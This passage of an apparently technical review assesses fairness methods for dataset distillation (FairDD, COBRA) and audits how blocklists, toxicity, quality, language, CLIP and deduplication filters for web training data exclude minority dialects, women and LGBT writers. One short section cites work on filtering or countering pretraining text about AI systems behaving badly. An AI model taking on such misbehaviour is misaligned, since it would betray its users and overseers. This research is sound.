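| BFFHQ, 10 | 44.8 (65.1) | 22.1 (68.4) | 15.8 | 15.7 (69.5) |
| BFFHQ, 50 | 60.3 (62.9) | 24.1 (72.6) | 19.8 | 15.1 (72.5) |
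| BFFHQ, 100 | 63.5 (65.8) | 22.5 (74.4) | 17.5 | 7.9 (74.2) |

Both methods narrow the gap in every row and raise accuracy. On CIFAR10-S and BFFHQ, the gap is well below the 49.0 and 64.0 points for a model trained on all the data.

The evidence that COBRA improves on FairDD is weaker. The COBRA paper compares them on seven datasets, using four distillation methods and three sizes, and COBRA has the smaller gap in 75 of the 84 comparisons. But in eight of the nine rows above, the FairDD paper reports a smaller gap for FairDD than the COBRA paper does. Compared with the FairDD paper's figures, COBRA's gap on UTKFace is slightly larger with ten images per class and clearly larger with 50 or 100. The two papers also report different results for ordinary DM and for the full data, so their setups differ in other ways.

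The improvement carries over to other types of network. When Moslemi and colleagues repeated their transfer test with COBRA, the gap stayed between 10 and 16 points on CIFAR10-S and between 8 and 16 on BFFHQ, whether they trained the original network, AlexNet, VGG11 or ResNet18. On UTKFace, however, the gap rose from 33.5 points with the original network to 42.5 with ResNet18, about the same as the gap with the full data. Accuracy on CIFAR10-S fell from 57.6% to between 46% and 52%.

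### Do FairDD and COBRA have different targets?

With squared distance, they don't. If a class has G groups and m is the plain average of their signals, then

Σ ‖Φ_a − Φ_S‖² = G ‖m − Φ_S‖² + Σ ‖Φ_a − m‖²

The left side is FairDD's loss. The last term doesn't involve the synthetic images, so changing them affects only G ‖m − Φ_S‖², which is G times COBRA's loss. FairDD's gradient with respect to the synthetic images therefore points in the same direction as COBRA's and is G times as large. DM uses squared distance, so for DM the two methods differ only in the size of their steps.

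Ordinary DM also leads to this target on average if it samples equal numbers of real images from each group, or if it weights each image in inverse proportion to its group's share of the class. With groups at 0, 0 and 1, for example, equal sampling and COBRA both give a target of 0.33. This contradicts the argument by Moslemi and colleagues that equal sampling can pull the target towards groups that lie close together and that COBRA avoids this. Their paper illustrates equal sampling in a diagram but reports no results for it.

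With DM and ten images per class, reweighting gave a gap of 25.6 points on CIFAR10-S, compared with 20.2 for COBRA. The gaps were 13.5 and 13.0 on digits with coloured backgrounds, and 14.1 and 15.7 on BFFHQ. On CIFAR10-S, reweighting is the simpler method and achieves 85% of COBRA's improvement.

Adding inverse-size weights to FairDD can overcorrect for group imbalance. FairDD already removes the effect of group size, so when Zhou and colleagues multiplied each group's term by the inverse of its size, the smaller group in a 90:10 class received 90% of the weight. On CIFAR10-S with 50 images per class, the gap between groups was 63.2 points, compared with 18.3 for unmodified FairDD.

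If the targets are the same, something else must explain why COBRA beats FairDD in 20 of the 21 comparisons that use DM. Three results suggest that other factors affected the experiments, some of them strongly.

The COBRA paper also reports versions that find the centre using ordinary distance, absolute distance, largest coordinate difference or the Huber loss instead of squared distance. With two groups, the midpoint has the smallest total distance under all four. Moslemi and colleagues start their search for the centre at the midpoint, so it should stay there. All these versions should therefore have the same target as standard COBRA on CIFAR10-S and BFFHQ, but the reported gaps range from 15.4 to 21.0 points on CIFAR10-S and from 15.7 to 30.0 on BFFHQ.

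The result with wrong group labels is even harder to reconcile with the theory. Moslemi and colleagues reversed the group labels of a random half of the training images. With two groups, the labels then contain no information about group membership, and COBRA's target becomes the ordinary average of the class. The gap on CIFAR10-S should therefore match DM's 56.3 points, but it was 37.0. If the experiment ran as described, more than half of COBRA's improvement on this dataset comes from something other than equal group weights.

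The COBRA paper reports that FairDD's gap on CIFAR10-S grows from 9.1 to 24.8 points as the larger group's share rises from 60% to 85%. FairDD's target doesn't depend on that share. The FairDD paper reports gaps of 16.4, 18.3 and 17.5 points at shares of 85%, 90% and 95%, with no clear trend.

Possible explanations include the larger steps in FairDD, different training settings and how each program draws its batches. Batches could matter a lot on BFFHQ, where only 0.5% of each class breaks the pattern. A random batch of 256 images from one class would contain none of these exceptions 28% of the time, leaving FairDD with nothing to match for that group. Running both methods with the same batches and adjusting the step size would settle the question.

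With other distances, the targets can differ. The distillation method IDC uses absolute distance. If two groups are at 0 and 1, every point between them has the same total absolute distance of 1, so FairDD's objective has the same value at the ordinary target of 0.1 as at 0.5. Absolute distance leads to a median, although Zhou and colleagues state in their theorem that it also leads to the plain average. COBRA computes the average first and has a single best point, which may explain part of its lead with IDC.

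Zhou and colleagues also prove that FairDD's loss is never smaller than the ordinary loss. They conclude that minimising FairDD's loss minimises the ordinary loss too, but this doesn't follow. In the 90:10 example, FairDD's loss is lowest at 0.5, where the ordinary loss is (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16 rather than the zero it reaches at 0.1.

### Balancing text before distilling it

Han and colleagues tried two ways to make distilled text datasets fairer. The first deletes examples until each class has equal numbers from both groups, then distils the rest. The second, adversarial training, adds a network trained to predict a person's group from the classifier's internal features. Distillation then adjusts the synthetic examples so that the classifier does its task well but the added network predicts the group poorly.

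They also applied both remedies to ordinary training, a comparison missing from the image papers. The table shows accuracy (%) and the difference in recall between groups, in percentage points.

| Training data | MOJI accuracy | MOJI gap | BIOS accuracy | BIOS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 72.3 | 38.8 | 82.3 | 14.9 |
| Full, balanced | 75.4 | 12.3 | 83.8 | 9.5 |
| Full, adversarial | 75.6 | 10.7 | 81.7 | 9.3 |
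| Distilled | 71.3 | 37.6 | 79.7 | 13.3 |
| Distilled, balanced | 75.7 | 11.2 | 73.2 | 9.3 |
| Distilled, adversarial | 72.8 | 29.3 | 80.3 | 12.3 |

On MOJI, which has two classes, 20 synthetic examples distilled from balanced data work as well as all the balanced data. On BIOS, which has 28 occupations, the distilled set is equally fair but loses more than ten points of accuracy. Han and colleagues suspect that ten examples per class are too few for BIOS, and accuracy rose steadily as they added more. Adversarial training helps much less in distillation than in ordinary training. However, Han and colleagues reused the adversarial strength from ordinary training because tuning it for distillation would take too long, so a better setting might exist.

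Because the balanced data is smaller, distilling BIOS takes 508 seconds instead of 3,453. But ordinary training on the balanced data takes only 32 seconds, so distillation would save time only after someone had trained about 17 models on the synthetic set, and those models would be less accurate.

### Correcting the final model instead

Another option is to distil as usual and correct for bias when training the final model. This often fails because the distilled set has already lost the small groups. Cui and colleagues applied SelecMix, a debiasing method that mixes dissimilar images of the same class, to the coloured digits that DM had distilled. Accuracy rose from 23.8% to 53.7%, still far below the 91.5% achieved with density weights. Moslemi and colleagues added a fairness objective to the final training on digits with coloured backgrounds, and the gap stayed at 100 points.

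Using a fairer network to produce the signals doesn't solve the problem either, because the average still weights each group by its size. DM's gap on CIFAR10-S was 57.2 points with such a network and 56.3 without it.

### Small gaps from models that barely work

The smallest gap for BFFHQ in the COBRA paper's main table comes from IDC with 100 images per class. In that setting, the gap is 5.3 points with COBRA and 5.6 with FairDD, but both models have an accuracy close to guessing, as does the model trained with unmodified IDC. These results are not evidence of fairness, because a model that labelled every face "young" would have an accuracy of 50% and a gap of zero. On UTKFace, where guessing among the three classes would give an accuracy of about 33%, COBRA with IDC and 100 images per class has an accuracy of 37.4% and a gap of 12.1 points.

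COBRA also has a version for MTT, which trains separate expert networks for each group and averages their weights. With ten images per class, it reduces the gap on BFFHQ from 33.0 to 9.1 points, but accuracy falls from 61.6% to 51.9%. Moslemi and colleagues suggest that ordinary MTT keeps shortcuts that improve accuracy, but judging age by sex can't improve accuracy on this test set, because each age class contains equal numbers of men and women. COBRA's version seems to have lost most of what ordinary MTT had learned about age, possibly because averaging the weights of separately trained networks often produces a poor network. On CIFAR10-S, the same change reduces the gap from 39.4 to 30.4 points and raises accuracy from 26.4% to 36.3%.

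### Comparisons with real data

Models trained on even the better distilled sets can be much less accurate than models trained on the full data. On UTKFace with DM and 50 images per class, COBRA reaches 74.8%, compared with 83.3% for the full data. On CIFAR10-S with 100 images per class, it reaches 62.4%, compared with 69.7%. BFFHQ is an exception, where COBRA reaches 74.2% and the full data 72.7%, probably because the model trained on all the data relies so heavily on sex.

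Those full-data models had no correction for bias. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Moslemi and colleagues compare their method with a model trained on all the data with reweighted or balanced groups. The closest comparison comes from Zhou and colleagues, who got 76.3% accuracy and a 3.7-point gap by training on the full balanced CelebA. Training on 100 images per class, distilled from the original CelebA using FairDD with DM, gave 68.8% accuracy and a 10.9-point gap. Someone who can store the balanced data would do better to train on it.

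The other missing comparison is with a small set of real images with equal groups. Zhou and colleagues compare FairDD with random real images, but these keep the original group proportions. A balanced subset of CIFAR10-S with 25 grey and 25 colour images per class would show what the synthetic images add. BFFHQ has about 48 exceptions in each class, enough for a balanced subset of about 96 real faces per class. On Waterbirds, random subsets of about 240 photographs with equal groups did very well.

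### Group labels and larger datasets

FairDD and COBRA need a group label for every training image. When Moslemi and colleagues hid some of the labels, they clustered the images by their pixels and gave each cluster its most common known label. On CIFAR10-S with ten images per class, the gap was 20.2 points with all of the labels known, 43.5 with 75% known and 52.9 with 5% known. The gap with 75% known is larger than the 37.0 points with half of the labels reversed, which is another reason to doubt that the labels explain all of these differences.

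Zhou and colleagues tested FairDD on digits with coloured backgrounds, using clusters instead of group labels. With DM, the results were about as fair as with true labels (12.4 points with clusters and 13.4 with true labels). Background colours are easy to cluster, however, and they report no such test on faces.

COBRA also needs more computation as the number of groups grows. It slows DM by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 with two groups and about 3 with ten. It slows gradient matching by a factor of about 4 with ten groups.

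Most of the evidence comes from small, simple images, but Zhou and colleagues also tested subsets of ImageNet with an artificial link between class and greyscale. On the Nette subset, FairDD reduced the gap for gradient matching from 46.0 to 34.1 points and raised accuracy from 40.7% to 44.8%. On TinyImageNet, the gap fell from 54.4 to 48.5 points, but accuracy was below 10%. Modern network designs are also an obstacle. When Zhou and colleagues distilled coloured digits with a three-layer vision transformer, FairDD reached only 26.7% accuracy, compared with 94.6% with a convolutional network.

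Moslemi and colleagues name healthcare and finance as areas where fair distillation matters, but they test only images of digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. Fair Wasserstein coresets are a related option for tabular data. For graphs, Cui and colleagues cite *Fair Graph Distillation* (Feng, Jiang and others, 2023).

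## Whom do the filters for web-scale training data leave out?

Most developers of large language models start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes spam, pornography and abuse as well as useful text. Nobody can read billions of pages, so developers use automated filters to choose which ones to keep. Most web filters select pages based on what they contain or what they resemble, whereas difficulty scores depend on a model's errors.

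A page must pass every filter, so small differences in pass rates between groups can compound. If five independent filters each keep 90% of one group's pages and 80% of another's, 59% of the first group's pages remain but only 33% of the second's.

### Blocklists

A blocklist removes any page that contains a listed word, whatever the context. C4, a corpus made from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, used a list of "bad" words originally written for a search engine's autocomplete. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with and without this filter. The filter removed 30 million of 395 million pages (8%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%), so the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the others.

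A single listed word is enough to remove a page, so longer pages are more likely to be removed. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a page of 400 words has about a 4% chance of removal, and a page of 4,000 words has a 33% chance. Pages from communities that use listed words more often, including those that have reclaimed a slur, are also more likely to be removed.

Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on geolocated tweets and census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. Many of the removed pages were not obscene. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of them into 50 clusters by topic, the largely sexual clusters held only 31% of the pages, while others covered subjects such as medicine and law.

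Among the identity terms tested, words for sexual orientations were most strongly associated with removal. In a sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Most of these pages therefore contained material the list was meant to catch.

The removal rate for everyday writing by Black Americans could be quite different from the 42% figure. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American Language (the paper's term for the dialect) checked C4 pages that the same model had assigned to it. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages where the model's confidence was 50 to 60%, but in only 23% where it was above 90%. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne.

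The blocklist also explains only part of the dialect's scarcity. By the model's estimate, the dialect makes up 0.11% of C4 even without the blocklist, and about 0.08% with it.

### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is trained on comments that people have labelled. It estimates the probability that people would call a text toxic, and the filter removes any text that scores above a threshold. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments mention the group they attack. The classifier therefore learns spurious correlations between toxicity and both the dialect and words like "Muslim", and the filter removes harmless text that contains them.

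In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested how biased labels affect a language model. They used the same labelled comments in four methods for making GPT-2's output less toxic, including further training on the non-toxic comments. They then measured the model's perplexity on harmless tweets. Higher perplexity means the model predicts a text less well. One method, PPLM, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities.

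Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. Stronger detoxification widened this gap, and at the strongest setting of one method, GeDi, perplexity was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers also found that the detoxified models strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in African American English.

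These experiments altered a model that had already been trained on unfiltered text. Filtering the original training data could have a smaller or larger effect, but a classifier trained on the same labels would make the same mistakes about which text is toxic.

### Quality and language classifiers

A quality classifier scores how closely a page resembles writing that the developers consider good. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one used for GPT-3. It is a logistic regression that separates Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl:

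P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − Σ w_i x_i))

Here x_i measures how often a word or short phrase occurs, w_i is its learned weight, and b is a constant. A group's writing scores lower if the group's usual topics and phrases are rare in the reference texts, even if the writing is good.

Gururangan and colleagues applied the classifier to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. On average, opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, other features being equal. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. Articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher.

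Each of these social effects is modest. The regression predicts a difference of about 13 points between a public school in an entirely urban county and one in an entirely rural county if the urban school has eight times as many students, local homes cost four times as much, and 60% of local adults have degrees instead of 20%. The school and area characteristics together explain only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

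The classifier measures quality poorly in other respects. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in its scores between news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and those they rate as unreliable. Its scores for English-exam essays depended far more on the exam question than on the grade the essay received.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of writers in *AboutMe*. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted what the owners said about their work and location, and ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. Rules used for Gopher, a language model, removed 47% of pages in a topic cluster about women's fashion and 19% of those in a cluster about law. Removing the tenth of pages that the GPT-3 classifier scored lowest eliminated 33% of home inspectors' pages.

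Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, even within the same topic. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. Pages by people in lower-prestige occupations tended to have lower quality scores, though the relationship was weak. The study did not measure race or gender, which fewer people state on such pages.

Language filters can exclude people who write in English. These filters estimate the probability that a page is English, and C4 required at least 99%. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages had the same text in two languages, and the filters also mistook foreign names and products for non-English text. The true gap could be larger, because Lucy and colleagues included only pages that another language filter had already scored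 above 50%.

### Recent audits of text filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted mentions of about 128,000 named people in each of five Common Crawl samples and applied seven filters. The table shows the percentage of mentions that four of the filters removed. "Postcolonial" includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
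|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, which is true of the blocklist and the toxicity classifier but not of the two quality filters. The quality filters remove a larger share of the mentions of men, and they remove far more text than the other two. By these figures, the blocklist lowers women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%, while the Reddit-based filter raises it to 24.7%. The people counted all have entries in Wikidata, a public database, so the results may not hold for less well-known people.

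*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on sentences that mention gender or origin: the C4 blocklist, a list of slurs, and two toxicity classifiers. The C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences with transgender terms and 48.5% of those with cisgender terms. It also flagged 61.4% of sentences that mention women and 47.3% of those that mention men. The list of slurs flagged fewer sentences with transgender terms (3.5%) than with cisgender terms (5.7%), because it contains no slurs specific to transgender people.

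These rates are high because the comparison includes only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. They show which filter flagged which sentences, but not what share of all text about transgender people the filters remove.

Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. One sentence they would have kept was from a review that praised a "baby dyke" and a drag queen as a film's best characters. The 88.5% probably overstates how often the filters are wrong, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The filters also miss harmful text. Of 257,210 sentences that none of them flagged, a newer safety model classified 2,948 as toxic or demeaning.

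Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language, especially in song lyrics and social media posts. They also estimated African American Language's share of 12 large corpora. It was 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, 0.03% in FineWeb, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages. Errors in the model used to identify the dialect affect all these figures, but they alone are unlikely to explain the thirtyfold difference between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu.

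Outsiders can audit only the filters that developers describe. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that disclosure had declined. Reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and several other models did not mention any filtering of harmful text.

### Matching images with captions

Datasets for image models pair web images with their alt text, the description that a website provides for people who cannot see the image. Much alt text is useless, so developers score each pair with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and texts into vectors. The score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. DataComp, a public benchmark, keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. An accurate caption can score too low to be kept if CLIP's training data contained few like it, and most captions in that data were in English.

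Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied this filter to 12.8 million DataComp pairs. In a random sample, 35.5% of captions were in English, and 48% of those English captions passed, so English would make up about 57% of the filtered data. Captions with words such as "gay" and "transgender" passed less often than those with other identity terms, and websites from non-Western countries generally had low pass rates.

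Hong and colleagues also used a commercial face-analysis tool to classify about 11,000 images that each showed one face. There were 42% more male than female faces before filtering and 64% more afterwards. From about the age of 20, images of women passed the filter less often than images of men, but images of girls passed more often than images of boys.

Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification" because groups that are already small lose the largest shares. It does not hold for every group. When they sorted the faces by race using CLIP's own vectors, the White cluster was the largest (67%), but it had a lower pass rate than the Latino and Black clusters. The Asian cluster had the lowest pass rate. They also acknowledge that differences in pass rates between groups may not be caused by who is pictured, since some groups' pictures may come from websites with better captions.

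### Removing near-duplicates

Web datasets contain many copies of the same image and many different photographs of nearly the same scene. SemDeDup, a widely used method, removes both. Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, describe how it works:

1. Turn every image into a vector with CLIP or a similar model.
2. Sort the vectors into clusters with k-means.
3. Within each cluster, treat images as duplicates if their cosine similarity is above 1 − ε.
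4. From each set of duplicates, keep the image furthest from the cluster's centre and delete the rest.

Clustering makes the search feasible. Comparing every pair in LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images, would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. Dividing the set into 50,000 equal clusters and comparing pairs only within each cluster takes about 3 × 10¹².

The rule for choosing which image to keep ignores who is in it. Suppose a set of near-duplicates contains four photographs of male doctors and one of a female doctor. The method keeps only one, and if it keeps a photograph of a man in most such sets, women become rarer in the dataset. A group also shrinks if the model rates photographs of its members as more similar to each other than photographs of other people, because more of them then count as duplicates.

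FairDeDup changes only the last step. The user lists groups in words, and the method averages the vectors of captions such as "A photo of a …" to get one vector for each group. Slyman and colleagues listed 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. As the method works through a cluster, it tracks how closely the images kept so far match each group on average. From the next set of duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches the group with the lowest average match.

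For example, suppose the average similarity so far is 0.24 for "man" and 0.18 for "woman". If three duplicates have similarities to "woman" of 0.15, 0.17 and 0.26, the method keeps the third and updates both averages. Comparing raw similarities may be a weakness. If a group's description matches all images poorly, its average will stay lowest, and the method will make most of its choices by similarity to that description, even when the group is already well represented.

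Slyman and colleagues trained CLIP-type models on the 375 million pairs of LAION-400M that were still online, and on a half of the data chosen by each method. The models trained on the halves had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet as the model trained on the full data. The table shows fairness results on FACET, a set of photographs of people in 52 occupations and other roles. It gives the difference in recall between two groups, in percentage points, as an average over the roles and for the worst role.

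| Groups compared | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine appearance | 10.4 / 30.3 | 11.3 / 34.6 | 10.9 / 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin | 10.0 / 35.4 | 11.2 / 34.2 | 10.5 / 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger | 6.3 / 26.8 | 5.9 / 23.0 | 7.5 / 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older | 9.8 / 25.2 | 9.6 / 24.8 | 8.7 / 15.3 |

FairDeDup does better than SemDeDup in seven of the eight comparisons, but most of the differences in the averages are small enough to be noise between training runs. The clearest gain is for older people, where the worst gap falls from 24.8 to 15.3 points. In a separate image search test, FairDeDup reduces imbalances by gender and race compared with SemDeDup but mostly increases those by age.

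Slyman and colleagues also pruned the FACET images, where people's groups are known, to measure the effect on the data itself. The share of people who did not look masculine fell from 32.9% to 31.9% with SemDeDup and to 32.3% with FairDeDup. FairDeDup cannot restore balance between clusters. If male and female dancers fall into different clusters, for example, it prunes each cluster separately.

### The case for filtering

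Filtering can keep a model from learning dangerous material, which matters most when developers release a model's weights and anyone can retrain it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports on models trained without text on dual-use biology, which could help people make weapons as well as medicines. The models' general abilities did not suffer, but they did poorly on tests used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge, even after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens meant to undo the protection.

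The evidence on abusive language is more mixed. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that models trained on more toxic text produced more toxic output at first. But they also represented toxicity more distinctly from other features, which made it easier to suppress afterwards. This benefit could shrink if the data contained too much toxic text.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found something similar for text about AI. Adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well improved a model's behaviour more than only removing discussion of AI systems behaving badly. The paper still suggests that developers may need to filter out especially harmful examples.

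The case for filtering is therefore strongest for specific dangerous knowledge. Filtering out virology also gives developers little reason to remove slang or pages about gay marriage. Broad blocklists are harder to defend, because they remove a lot of harmless text by and about small groups, and developers can also reduce abusive output after the main training run. But Xu and colleagues showed that detoxification at that later stage can hurt the same groups.

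### Searching for unsafe text by its influence

Data attribution is a way to find harmful text without relying on its wording. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) looks for the training examples that most influence a model's unsafe answers.

*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, removed the 30 training examples that one such method, LESS, ranked as most unsafe, then retrained the model. In one of the benchmark's settings, this made the model safer than removing the 30 examples chosen by WildGuard, a safety classifier.

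Thirty examples is tiny compared with the billions of pages in a web corpus, and attribution takes far more computation than a word list or a small classifier. For now, attribution is more practical for the smaller datasets that developers use to fine-tune models. It could also repeat the mistakes of earlier filters, because if the unsafe answers used as a reference contain slang or mention a minority, harmless training examples with the same features may rank highly too.

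### Group thresholds and published removal rates

A developer could set a separate threshold for each group. Suppose a toxicity filter with a threshold of 0.5 removes 5% of harmless pages in one dialect and 20% in another. Raising the second dialect's threshold until the filter removes only 5% of its harmless pages would equalise the error rates for harmless pages, but more of that dialect's abusive pages would get through. Equal total removal rates would be a worse target, because the groups' pages may contain different amounts of abuse.

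No published study seems to have tested this on a web-scale corpus, and it would be difficult to do well. The filter would need a dialect label for each page, and when Deas and colleagues had three native speakers check the dialect model's labels, the speakers rejected more than half. The filter would also need a definition of "harmless", but when the same speakers judged whether texts were stereotyped, they agreed no more often than chance would predict.

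Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues want every word list to come with figures on how often it flags text about different groups. To be useful, the figures should come from a random sample of all the text, and people from the affected groups should check some of what the filter removed. Dodge and colleagues could audit the C4 blocklist only because they had the corpus both with and without the blocklist applied. The team behind Dolma, another open corpus, checked its toxicity classifier on several English dialects before releasing the data.

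Dodge and colleagues recommend not using blocklists. That would bring back some of the missing text, but this text wouldn't necessarily be a good example of how people write. Deas and colleagues judged that more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4, which had already passed the blocklist, may be inappropriate for a model to imitate. Some of the posts came from companies' social media accounts. Gururangan and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting text from people who are poorly represented on the web, though Lucy and colleagues point out that some writers would rather not be in the training data at all.
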